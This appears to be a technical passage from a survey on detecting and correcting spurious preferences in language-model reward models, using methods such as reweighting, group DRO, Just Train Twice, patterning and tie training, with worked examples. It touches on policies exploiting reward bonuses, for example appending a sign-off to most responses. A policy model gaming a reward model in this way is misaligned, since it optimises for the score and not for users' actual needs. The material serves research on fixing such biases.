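All the methods that edit responses assume that the edit changes only the feature being tested, but language models also make other corrections. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos, whatever it was asked to change. If a reward model penalizes typos, the edited response scores higher because of the corrections, and a feature with no effect can look like a bias.

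The remedy is to edit each response twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. The developer compares the two edited versions and ignores the original. Editing removes typos from both, so the effect of removing them cancels out. Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer on average if the side effects are the same whether the edit adds or removes the feature, and if they add to the score without interacting with the feature. The first condition can fail. When He and colleagues had a language model rate plain edits from 1 to 10 for how little else they changed, additions averaged 9.4 and removals 8.0. Pointing the editor to the exact passage to change raised the average for removals to 9.3.

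Wang and colleagues edit each response only once and compare the result with the original. To guard against side effects, they use three editing models. A language model checked edits from each one and rated at least 95% of them 9 or 10 out of 10. The measured effects still sometimes differed between editors. Writing long bullet points instead of short ones raised the score by 6.37 points with one editor, 0.27 with another and 0.99 with the third, and this candidate bias failed the final test.

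An exact phrase is much easier to test than a style because a short program can append "Hope this helps!" or triple every space without changing anything else. But adding a phrase also lengthens the response, which can have a large effect when the response is short. Several of the original answers in the conspiracy theory topic were refusals of a few words, such as "I can't help with that." Adding a sentence about professional support also makes these answers longer and less curt, and the reward model may be responding to that. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length to the same answers would help separate this effect from the effect of mentioning professional support.

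### Deciding which preferences are mistakes

R(A) measures what the reward model does and doesn't depend on the judge. The judge matters when deciding whether the preference is a mistake. The preference involving triple spaces is hard to defend. The suggestion to see a mental health professional is more debatable, because the judge usually preferred answers without it, but many people would consider it kind and reasonable if the user is distressed.

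Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable enough, but results from Bukharin and colleagues suggest otherwise. In their tests of attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, people judged 83% of the attacks successful, DeepSeek-R1 71%, and Llama 405B only 24%. The language models had to prefer the same response in both orders, which lowers their figures, but a gap this large between two capable judges means that the choice of judge can determine what counts as a bias. A judge that shares the reward model's preferences would also remove real biases from the search, because every feature it favors fails the condition on J.

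### A search with no end

Wang and colleagues' search found no biases in 13 of the 20 topics, but the reward model may still have biases there. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches preference data, has the same difficulty. It tested 95 candidate features on the section of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions and found none significant. This could mean that the data has no surface patterns, or that it has patterns the search can't express. Researchers also keep finding new kinds of bias in reward models that have already been studied closely. For example, Fein and colleagues found preferences for the styles of particular language models and for the order of answers.

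Cost also limits the search. Calls to the judge were the main expense for Wang and colleagues, who tested only one family of reward models.

Once someone has named a feature, however, testing it takes few examples, even when it is one of thousands of candidates. With 10,000 candidates, counting wins takes 96 pairs to reach the corrected threshold if the feature wins 75% of them. Judging by the margins of error for "Hope this helps!", probing would reach the same threshold with 20 to 70 edited answers, and the developer can make as many as needed.

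This suggests drawing candidates from the training data and testing them with the reward model. A developer could list every closing line that occurs in at least five training pairs, append each one to 100 ordinary answers, and call the judge only for lines that raise the score. Testing 10,000 lines this way takes about a million reward model scores, roughly twice as many as a training run with 8 responses to each of 60,000 prompts. The list would include "Hope this helps!" even in the five-pair variant, where no test based on counting could detect it. This method would miss features that aren't fixed strings and preferences that came from pretraining rather than the preference pairs.

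## Reweighting and deleting training pairs

A developer who has confirmed that a reward model favors "Hope this helps!" can search the training data for the cause. In the invented example, a text search finds 30 pairs in which the response with the phrase wins and 10 counterexamples. The developer can then change how much each of these pairs counts in training, without editing any response. Researchers developed most methods of this kind for image and text classification, where the spurious features appeared throughout the data.

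### Giving the counterexamples more weight

An importance weight multiplies an example's loss. It equals the share of the data that this kind of example should have, divided by the share it has. If the phrase is worthless, responses with it should win half the time. In the data they win 75% of the time, so each win gets a weight of 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 and each counterexample gets 0.5/0.25 = 2. Only the ratio between the two weights matters for the phrase, so the developer can instead leave the wins at 1 and give the counterexamples a weight of 3.

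In the model with a single adjustable number w, the bonus for the phrase, the best w is now the logarithm of weighted wins over weighted losses:

w = ln(30 / (3 × 10)) = ln 1 = 0

Training also starts at w = 0, where the gradients from the weighted pairs cancel, so the result doesn't depend on when the developer stops.

Unequal weights make the data somewhat less informative. With uᵢ as the weight of pair i, the usual formula for the effective number of pairs gives

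(Σuᵢ)² / Σuᵢ² = (30 × 1 + 10 × 3)² / (30 × 1² + 10 × 3²) = 3,600 / 120 = 30

The 40 reweighted pairs thus carry as much information as 30 equally weighted ones. Deleting 20 of the wins at random would also balance the data, but would leave only 20 pairs. Either loss is trivial in a dataset of 80,000. A more important effect of reweighting is that half of the weight rests on ten pairs, so any labeling mistake among them also counts three times.

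A weight of 3 is also right only if nothing else explains the wins. Suppose the answers with the phrase came from a better model, and other features already predict that they will win 75% of the time. The reward model would then give the phrase no bonus, and tripling the counterexamples' weight would push w down to −1.10, penalizing a harmless phrase. The developer should therefore measure the bonus on edited answers before choosing the weights, and again after retraining.

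In the harsher variant, the phrase won all 5 of its pairs, so there is no counterexample to upweight. Giving those wins less weight slows the growth of w, but w still has no finite optimum. For example, cutting their weight to a third would leave w at about 0.07 at the point in training where it would otherwise have reached 0.19.

### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds and their two larger datasets, adjusts the weights during training. The developer sorts the examples into groups, and training minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

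minimize the maximum over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ lossᵢ, summed over the n_g examples in g

For the phrase, the natural groups are the wins, the counterexamples and all other pairs. In the one-number model, their average losses are ln(1 + e^(−w)), ln(1 + e^w) and ln 2, respectively. A positive w raises the loss on the counterexamples above ln 2, and a negative w raises the loss on the wins above ln 2, so the optimum is again w = 0, and the developer doesn't have to work out the factor of 3 to reach it.

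This no longer works without counterexamples. In the five-pair variant, any positive bonus brings the loss on the wins below ln 2. The other 79,995 pairs are then the worst group, and their loss doesn't depend on w, so the objective is the same for a bonus of 0 and a bonus of 10.

Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, notes that group DRO can overfit very small groups and needs strong regularization. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example, though a text search can supply those for an exact phrase. Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses, so that training puts more emphasis on small groups. With 10 counterexamples and 30 wins, this would move the optimum to about −0.13·C, a slight penalty for the phrase.

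### Why a large network can undo the weights

Reweighting works well in the calculations above because the bonus is a single number, which can't fit both the wins and the counterexamples. A large network can fit both by memorizing the ten counterexamples from other details, such as their prompts, while keeping the bonus.

Suppose the bonus w is 1.10 and the network has memorized the ten counterexamples well enough to score the chosen response 3.9 points higher in each. Each counterexample then pushes w down with a force of only 0.02, so all ten at triple weight push with a total force of 0.6. If the network hasn't memorized the 30 wins, each one pushes w up with a force of 0.25, for a total of 7.5, and the bonus grows even though the developer balanced the data.

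If the network fits every pair, all the losses approach zero, whatever their weights. Consistent with this, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weights had a significant effect early in training, but it faded as training went on. For most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256, they eventually couldn't distinguish the result from training without weights. An L2 penalty on the network's parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, another common form of regularization, did not. A replication on toy datasets and small color photographs, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), came to the same conclusion.

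When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps making the parameters larger, and their direction approaches the one with the widest margin between the decision boundary and the closest examples. Reweighting the examples doesn't change this limiting direction, as long as every weight is positive. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a similar theory for deep networks.

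Group DRO has the same weakness, since a model that fits everything has almost no loss in its worst group either. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ordinary training, first letting the networks train until they fitted nearly every example and then stopping them early. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test examples:

| Dataset | Ordinary, fully trained | Group DRO, fully trained | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
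|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Celebrity hair color | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. An L2 penalty worked about as well as early stopping on the two image datasets, but only at 1,000 to 10,000 times the default strength, and it didn't help the language model that classified sentence pairs.

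Reweighting probably works better for reward models, because developers often train them for a single pass over the data. A weight of 3 then makes a pair's only update about three times as large, and the model has much less opportunity to memorize exceptions than it would over many passes.

A developer can also limit memorization by retraining only the last layer on balanced data. In a reward model, this layer computes the score from a few thousand internal values, so it has far too few weights to memorize 80,000 pairs. *Complexity Matters* found that networks learn real and spurious features in largely separate parts, and that retraining the last layer helps mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious part. It tested common features, so it is uncertain whether a rare phrase gets its own part. The balanced data would still need to include counterexamples.

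### Looking for counterexamples in a model's mistakes

When the spurious feature is unknown, the training pairs can't be sorted into groups and balanced. Two well-known methods instead try to find the counterexamples by assuming that a model learns the spurious feature first and therefore gets those pairs wrong.

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains two models side by side. One is deliberately biased. If P is the probability that it gives to the correct answer, its loss is

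(1 − P^g) / g

where g is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by P^g, so examples that the model already gets right count for more. With g = 0.7, an example at P = 0.9 counts almost five times as much as one at P = 0.1. The model keeps reinforcing whatever it learned first.

The second model uses the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by

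ln P_B / (ln P_B + ln P_D)

where P_B and P_D are the probabilities that the biased and second models give to the correct answer. If the second model is undecided at 0.5, an example that the biased model gets badly wrong, at 0.1, receives a weight of 0.77. One that it gets right, at 0.9, receives 0.13.

*Just Train Twice*, by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), is simpler. The developer trains an ordinary model for a short time, collects the training examples it misclassifies into an error set E, and then trains a new model with those examples upweighted:

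loss = λ_up · (sum of losses over E) + (sum of losses over all other examples)

For a reward model, E would contain the pairs in which the first model scored the rejected response higher. On four image and text datasets, the method improved accuracy on the worst group by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training, closing 75% of the gap to group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2%. Liu and colleagues needed no group labels on the training data, but they found a small validation set with group labels essential for choosing λ_up and the length of the first stage.

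Later comparisons were less favorable to these methods. Fazla and Hashemi compiled worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and on a set of colored digits in which color almost always matches the label. Some of the figures come from other papers, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Needs group labels on training data | Waterbirds | Colored digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with balanced classes | No | 81.2% | 56.6% |
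| Ordinary training with balanced groups | Yes | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 58.7% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Fazla and Hashemi's method | No | 91.9% | 83.4% |

On Waterbirds, Learning from Failure did worse than ordinary training. Balancing the groups did almost as well as group DRO on Waterbirds, much better on the digits, and slightly better on the two other image datasets that Fazla and Hashemi tested. Their method estimates how difficult each example's real and spurious features are, then trains an ordinary model on a selected tenth of the data. Nguyen's method, which trains a network on one part of the data and retrains its classification layer on another, also compared favorably with group DRO and Just Train Twice.

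### Why early mistakes don't reveal a rare feature

*Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) says Learning from Failure assumes that a bias does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real signal. But a rare phrase can do harm even though a reward model learns it late. When the bonus for a feature that differs in every pair and wins 60% of the time is halfway to its optimum, the bonus for "Hope this helps!" is still less than 0.001 points. The phrase causes no mistakes in a first model stopped at that stage.

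It does make mistakes because of common features. Suppose it has learned only to prefer longer responses, and the shorter response won 40% of the time. The error set then contains about 32,000 pairs. If length is unrelated to the phrase, these include about 12 of the phrase's 30 wins and 4 of its 10 counterexamples. With λ_up = 20, the weighted wins total 18 + 12 × 20 = 258 and the weighted losses total 6 + 4 × 20 = 86. The ratio is still 3 to 1, so the phrase's bonus stays at 1.10.

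Training the first model for longer doesn't solve the problem. By the time a large network has learned the phrase, it may have fitted nearly every training pair, leaving the error set almost empty. Liu and colleagues limit the first model's training partly to avoid this.

In the five-pair variant, Just Train Twice can make the bias worse. If the response with the phrase won a pair despite being otherwise worse, the first model is likely to get that pair wrong. Just Train Twice then upweights the pair, which strengthens the evidence in favor of the phrase. With three such pairs and λ_up = 20, the five wins would count as 62.

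The assumption can also fail for common features. In an example from *Complexity Matters*, the real and spurious features both consist of steps of increasing difficulty. The network learns the two at the same time, and methods that rely on its early errors can fail completely. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a case where the spurious feature is simpler than the real one. It describes the premise of Just Train Twice as a highly nontrivial condition that lacks theoretical justification.

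These methods are also very hard to tune when the feature is rare. In the example, only one pair in 8,000 goes against the bias, so a validation set would need 800,000 pairs to contain about a hundred counterexamples.

### Deleting pairs and starting again

Deleting a pair is the same as giving it a weight of zero. When a feature is rare, this removes little data. Deleting all 40 pairs removes 0.05% of the data, whereas deleting every pair whose responses differ in length would leave almost nothing. Deletion also works in the five-pair variant, where no positive weights can remove the evidence for the phrase.

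Deletion removes the direct evidence that the phrase is good but adds no evidence that it is worthless. How the new reward model scores the phrase will depend on the language model it started from and on similar phrases in the remaining data. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data without any bold text, and it still had a slight bias toward bold text.

After deleting pairs, the developer has to train a new model from the beginning. Yang and colleagues tested two shortcuts on image classifiers that had learned the strongest of the study's noise patterns from 3 to 100 altered images. First, they removed the altered images and continued training for another 70 passes, as many as in the original training. Second, they used group influence functions, which estimate what the network's parameters would have been without those images. On all three datasets, both methods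 left the learned correlation about as strong as before.

In the one-number model, pairs without the phrase don't change w, so 70 more passes over them leave the bonus unchanged. This may explain why continued training fails. Weight decay would eventually shrink the bonus, but usually far too slowly to matter. In a real network, changes to related features might move the bonus a little.

Influence functions have a different problem. To first order, removing a set S of training pairs changes w by

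Δw ≈ (sum of the loss gradients over S) / H

where H is the curvature of the total loss, here 40 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 7.5. At the optimum, the gradients of the 30 wins and the 10 counterexamples cancel exactly. The formula therefore predicts that deleting all 40 pairs would change nothing, although a model retrained without them would have no reason to give the phrase any bonus. For deleting 20 of the wins, it predicts a change of −0.67, when the true change is −1.10. Estimates like this may still help a developer choose which pairs to delete, as long as retraining follows.

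Yang and colleagues also mention differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example can change the model much. The protection weakens quickly for larger groups of examples. At a strict setting of ε = 0.1, five pairs together can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.6 (e^0.5), but 40 pairs can change it by a factor of up to 55 (e^4). The noise can also reduce accuracy significantly.

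### Patterning: computing a weight for every pair

*Patterning in Practice* chooses weights for training pairs by their expected effect on RM-Bench, a benchmark where style favors the correct response on the Easy split and the incorrect one on the Hard split. The paper trains a 9-billion-parameter reward model on 74,508 pairs from the open Skywork dataset.

To predict the effect of reweighting each pair, they would ideally retrain the model once per pair. Instead, they let the trained model's parameters wander randomly around their final values, with a pull toward low training loss, and recorded 400 slightly different versions. For each version, they measured the loss on the benchmark splits and on the training pairs. The susceptibility of split i to pair j is

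χᵢⱼ = −Cov(loss on split i, loss on pair j − average training loss)

If the versions that do better on pair j also tend to do better on the Hard split, this number is negative, and giving pair j more weight should lower the loss on Hard. Susceptibilities are closely related to influence functions. Wang and colleagues use them only to choose the weight of each pair, and then train a new reward model.

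They next specify how the three losses should change. Their main target was dμ = (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. The weight of pair j is then

ρⱼ = 1 + α · (χ⁺ dμ)ⱼ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities. It gives the smallest overall change in the weights that would produce the target if effects simply added up. The constant α, set to 250, controls the strength of the change. For the 5.3% of pairs whose weights came out negative, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value.

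| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | −1.4 |

The figures are averages over five training runs. The gain on Hard is comparable to the best reported for SteerRM, which changes a reward model's internal activations rather than its training data. The gain was very uneven, at 36.0 points on chat and 0.3 on code. The loss on Easy is partly desirable, since a model that relies less on style gets less help from it there.

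These tests are not independent, because Wang and colleagues computed the weights from RM-Bench itself and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and α. But the weights do more than penalize length. Weights of a similar size computed from length alone raised Hard accuracy to 72.0%, but lowered Easy accuracy to 46.3% and the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues did not tune the length-only weights, so a milder version might do better.

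Each reward model trained for only one pass over the data, which supports the idea that weights can still have a strong effect when the network has little chance to memorize. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, and each new target requires another training run. The developer can spread this compute over several models by reusing the weights. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a smaller model in the same family and 13.6 for a larger one, but only 2.8 for a Llama model.

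### A small group of pairs with a large effect

The new weights caused one serious regression. RM-Bench includes harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the correct response to these prompts is a helpful answer. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons for these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues were suspicious of training pairs in which the judge had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. They found 2,112 pairs (2.8% of the data) with a refusal as the rejected response and a chosen response at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall, and had swapped the labels of more than a quarter of them. It was pushing against length, so it treated them as examples of the bias.

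Resetting just these weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3, so the group accounted for about 70% of it. The gain on Hard remained, at 14.6 points. A small, consistent group of pairs can control how a reward model behaves on a whole class of prompts, even when 97% of the data is about something else. This group is still more than 50 times as large as the group of 40 pairs with "Hope this helps!".

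A second target, with separate goals for each type of prompt, avoided most of the regression without manual correction. Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points, but the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points.

### Patterning for a rare phrase

Patterning needs a benchmark that already measures the bias, and RM-Bench doesn't test sign-offs. A developer who knows enough to add such a test can also find the 40 training pairs with a text search and set their weights by hand. The 2,000 GPU-hours make more sense for a trait that a text search can't find, such as excessive warmth, or for a preference that the reward model learned from pairs that don't contain the phrase.

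Unlike positive weights, label swapping can create counterexamples. In the five-pair variant, the developer could swap the labels of two pairs and give each a weight of 1.5. The phrase would then have three wins and three weighted losses, which brings w to zero. The reward model would also learn the wrong preference about everything else in those two pairs, but this would do little harm in a dataset of 80,000 pairs.

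Finding such pairs automatically would be harder. With 400 recorded versions of the model, the estimated correlation between a benchmark loss and the loss on an unrelated training pair has a standard error of at least 0.05. Among 74,508 unrelated pairs, about 200 would have a correlation above 0.15 or below −0.15 by chance. The 40 pairs with the phrase would therefore stand out only if their correlations were considerably stronger than that.

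## Adding counterfactual pairs and ties

If the training data has too few counterexamples, a developer can write new ones. One way is to add "Hope this helps!" to the rejected response in an existing preference pair and keep the label, so that the response with the phrase loses. Another is to make a tie by copying a response, adding the phrase to the copy, and training on the two versions with each one labeled as the winner half the time.

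The invented example had only ten counterexamples to reweight, and the five-pair variant had none. By adding new pairs, the developer can choose how often the phrase appears in the training data and how often the response containing it is preferred. Almost any of the 79,960 pairs without the phrase can be used to make these new pairs.

### How many ties it takes

The two versions in a tie differ only in the phrase, so nothing else can explain which one wins. If the developer adds T ties and the phrase wins half of them, its best weight is

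w = ln((30 + T/2) / (10 + T/2))

| Ties added | Win share q | Weight w | Policy responses with the phrase (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 54% |
| 40 | 0.625 | 0.51 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.571 | 0.29 | 0.4% |
| 400 | 0.523 | 0.09 | 0.06% |

With 400 ties, the phrase wins 230 of 440 pairs, and its weight falls from 1.10 to 0.09. The dataset grows by only 0.5%.

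Extra ties can't turn the bonus into a penalty. At w = 0, the gradients from the ties cancel. When w is positive, the ties in which the response with the phrase is labeled the loser have larger gradients than those in which it is labeled the winner, so training on the ties moves w toward zero but not past it. In the five-pair variant, w had no finite optimum without ties, and adding 400 ties puts the optimum at 0.02.

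This only works if the labels balance. If the developer flips a coin for each of the 400 ties, the number of wins has a standard deviation of 10, and w could end up anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.27. Using every tie twice, once with each winner, removes this variation. So does a loss that averages the two outcomes:

tie loss = −½ · [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the gap between the two scores. The loss is smallest when the scores are equal.

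None of the studies described here tested this number of ties on such a rare phrase. But Zhang and colleagues needed only about 100 format-only pairs to create a preference for lists, so a few hundred ties should be enough to prevent a preference for the phrase. The ties should cover many topics, because a network could otherwise learn to ignore the phrase in recipes but still reward it in Python answers.

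### Overshooting into a penalty

Writing the phrase into rejected responses can overcorrect the bias. Suppose the two responses in each new pair would otherwise get the same score. Then 20 new pairs bring the phrase's totals to 30 wins and 30 losses, which makes w zero, but 400 new pairs make w equal to ln(30/410) = −2.6.

Each new pair has less effect when the chosen response already scores higher, as it usually does. If the chosen response leads by d points before the developer adds the phrase to the rejected one, the pair pushes the phrase's bonus w down with a gradient of size σ(w − d). At w = 0, this is 0.5 for d = 0 but only 0.12 for d = 2. With a lead of 2 points in every pair, about 84 pairs cancel the bonus, and 400 produce a penalty of about 1 point. The right number of pairs depends on these leads, which change during training, so the developer has to keep measuring the bonus on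 edited answers.

A penalty on an empty sign-off may be acceptable, since the policy would stop writing it. The penalty is more of a problem if it spreads to similar closings that users like, or if the penalized feature is sometimes useful.

RewardExplainer's retraining also used this recipe. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They took pairs from the Skywork training data in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to limit the shift away from normal data, then fine-tuned existing reward models on the mixture.

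After fine-tuning, the models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority on counterfactual test pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared how often models and people preferred the version with more of the feature. The average gap between the two fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

The results varied a lot between features:

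| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The two increases are overcorrections. Before fine-tuning, the models chose the version with lists about as often as people did, and the flattering version less often. The models had no excess preference to remove, so the new pairs pushed them below the human level. A developer could avoid this by measuring the preference first and adding pairs only where it is too strong.

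### Working without a named feature

Both recipes require the developer to know which phrase to add. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *RRM* (robust reward model) by mixing responses between prompts. For each prompt, they borrow the pairs of responses written for two other prompts. They label each of the prompt's own two responses as better than each of the four borrowed ones, which gives eight new pairs, and label any two borrowed responses as tied, which gives six more. A response moved to another prompt keeps its stock phrases but loses its relevance, so the new pairs help the reward model separate the two.

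The original dataset had 700,000 pairs, and this procedure would add 14 times as many. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million pairs in total.

In the invented example, each response with the phrase would appear in four new wins, four new losses and six ties. The wins and losses have little effect on the phrase's weight, w, because relevance already explains them. The 40 responses bring 240 ties, which would lower w to ln(150/130), or 0.14. Using a random half of the ties would give 0.25, before the filter removes any more. The number of ties grows with the number of responses that contain the phrase, so the method doesn't become weaker as a feature gets rarer. A real network could still learn to drop the bonus for the phrase in off-topic answers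 and keep it in relevant ones.

Liu and colleagues tested RRM by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They sampled 8 or 64 responses to each test prompt, added the same opening to a random 5% to 50% of them, and had RRM and an ordinary reward model each pick the best. RRM picked responses with the opening less often than the ordinary model did. In training, the opening was consistently in the chosen response, like the phrase in the five-pair variant, but it appeared in about 70,000 pairs.

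On RewardBench, RRM raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Policies trained with it had a length-corrected win rate of 52.5% against GPT-4, up from 33.5%. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only to 51.7%, so most of the general improvement came from comparing relevant responses with borrowed ones. Liu and colleagues don't report results for the planted opening without the ties. Bukharin and colleagues also found RRM's method effective in their experiments.

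*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that identifies good qualities instead of spurious features. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one quality at a time. Crome trains the reward model on the resulting pairs and on ties made by placing two answers under an unrelated question. For the ties, it uses the averaged loss given above.

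The rewritten pairs provide no direct evidence about "Hope this helps!", because a careful rewrite keeps the phrase in both versions or in neither. The ties do provide some, and reusing each of the phrase's 40 pairs once as a tie, under an unrelated question, would lower the phrase's weight to 0.51.

For one 9-billion-parameter model, Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. Every version of Crome with ties did better than the version without them.

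Srivastava and colleagues argue that Crome also handles rare spurious features, because its advantage in best-of-n sampling held as n increased, and rare features are more likely to appear when n is large. In their head-to-head comparison, the responses Crome chose beat the ordinary reward model's about twice as often as they lost, both at n = 4 (28.1% wins, 13.9% losses, 58.0% ties) and at n = 32 (44.8% wins, 21.9% losses, 33.3% ties). This is weak evidence about rare features, because n went no higher than 32, and a phrase that ends one response in 4,000 would appear among 32 responses for only 0.8% of prompts.

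### Using counterfactuals to set weights

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, write counterfactual responses but don't train on them as new pairs. Fixed rules edit the chosen response to neutralize formatting, verbosity, tone or stock expressions. During training, DynaCF measures how much each edit changes the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. It then gives the original pair a weight of

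max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. The developer has to choose the surface features in advance, and a sign-off would need a rule that deletes it.

With such a rule, a bonus of w would reduce the weight of each of the phrase's 30 wins to 1 − w. The ten counterexamples would keep their full weight, because DynaCF edits only chosen responses and the chosen responses in those pairs don't contain the phrase. Without the penalty for reversals, w would settle at about 0.47. In the five-pair variant, w would still have no finite optimum, as would be the case with any positive weights.

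On the Hard split of RM-Bench, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 38.5%. At that point, the model had not yet learned the preferences the weights were meant to correct. This problem is greater for a rare phrase, which a model learns late.

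### What tie training guarantees

Moya and colleagues developed a theory of training on ties. Suppose a share α of the training pairs are ordinary comparisons and the rest are ties. For a single spurious feature, their Corollary 6.3 says that the ties shrink its weight to at most this fraction of its original size:

α·λ₀ / (α·λ₀ + (1 − α)·σ²)

Here λ₀ is the average squared difference in the feature between the two responses in an ordinary pair, and σ² is the same average for the ties. For the phrase, λ₀ is the difference rate, 0.0005, and σ² is 1 because every tie differs in the phrase. With 80,000 ordinary pairs and 400 ties, the fraction is 40/440, or one eleventh. The small-gap approximation behind this result gave the phrase a weight of 1.0 without ties, so with them it gives 0.09, which matches the exact calculation.

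Rare features need fewer ties, because the ties only have to outnumber the pairs in which the feature already differs. If a feature differed in all 80,000 pairs, shrinking its weight by the same factor would take 800,000 ties.

The guarantee assumes that score gaps are small and that the two responses in a tie are equally good. Moya and colleagues' more general result, Theorem 6.2, limits a combined measure of all the spurious weights, so individual weights may not shrink. A feature can keep its weight if it doesn't differ between the two responses in any tie.

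In the hotel experiment, irrelevant details such as building age predicted the better hotel. Ties made up 70% of the training mixture, each pairing two hotels of nearly equal value with very different irrelevant details. When Moya and colleagues reversed the correlation, accuracy was 87% with ties and 64% without them. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed at 92%. The ties were only approximate, so small differences in quality don't seem to prevent the method from working.

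The theory doesn't include a method for constructing the ties. Moya and colleagues suggest editing a known feature, editing each feature on a list of suspected ones, or combining responses from different prompts, as in RRM. The theory doesn't cover the third option, because two responses written for other prompts usually differ in content as well as style.

### Choosing which ties to add

*Selective Tie Learning* asks which ties to take from a large pool when the developer can afford only some of them. It measures a model's reliance on spurious features by squaring the part of each score gap that comes from them and averaging over the training pairs. For a single phrase, this average is

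E = p · w²

"Hope this helps!" has p = 0.0005 and w = 1.10, so it contributes 0.0006 to E. A feature that differs in every pair and has a weight of 0.41 contributes 0.16. If the reward model had both preferences, entirely removing its bonus for the phrase would lower E by less than half a percent.

A single tie shows the bonus much more clearly. Its two versions of a response differ only in the phrase, so the gap between their scores equals the bonus, 1.10 points, however rarely the phrase occurs. For a tie that varies the common feature, the gap is only 0.41 points.

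The paper proposes two selection rules. Pure margin selection scores both responses in every tie and takes the ties with the largest gaps between the two scores. The other rule estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much E would fall if the developer added that tie. This takes more computation because it requires the gradient of the loss on each tie and the curvature of the loss.

In the exact formula for influence, p cancels out. The phrase contributes little to E, but few training pairs constrain its weight, so one tie changes that weight a lot. In the invented example, a tie that varies the phrase has nearly nine times the influence of one that varies the common feature.

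For neural networks, however, the paper estimates the curvature from 1,000 comparisons and adds a constant to keep the calculation stable. Most such samples would contain no pair that differs in the phrase, and the constant would be much larger than the phrase's true curvature. With the same relative constant and E still weighted by natural frequency, the phrase's tie would have about one-fourteenth as much influence as the common feature's tie. Margins are therefore a safer guide to rare features.

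The paper proves that, among rules that use only the gaps, pure margin selection is the best on average if the spurious differences in the pool are normally distributed with the same pattern as in the training data. A phrase that is almost always absent doesn't fit that assumption, but a large gap is still direct evidence of a bonus.

The language-model experiments used the hotel task and a second task in which safe responses usually contained more blue diamond emojis than unsafe ones. The table gives accuracy after training with 500 of 2,000 available ties and reversing the correlation:

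| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The features in both tasks were very common, so the experiments don't show how well either rule finds rare ones.

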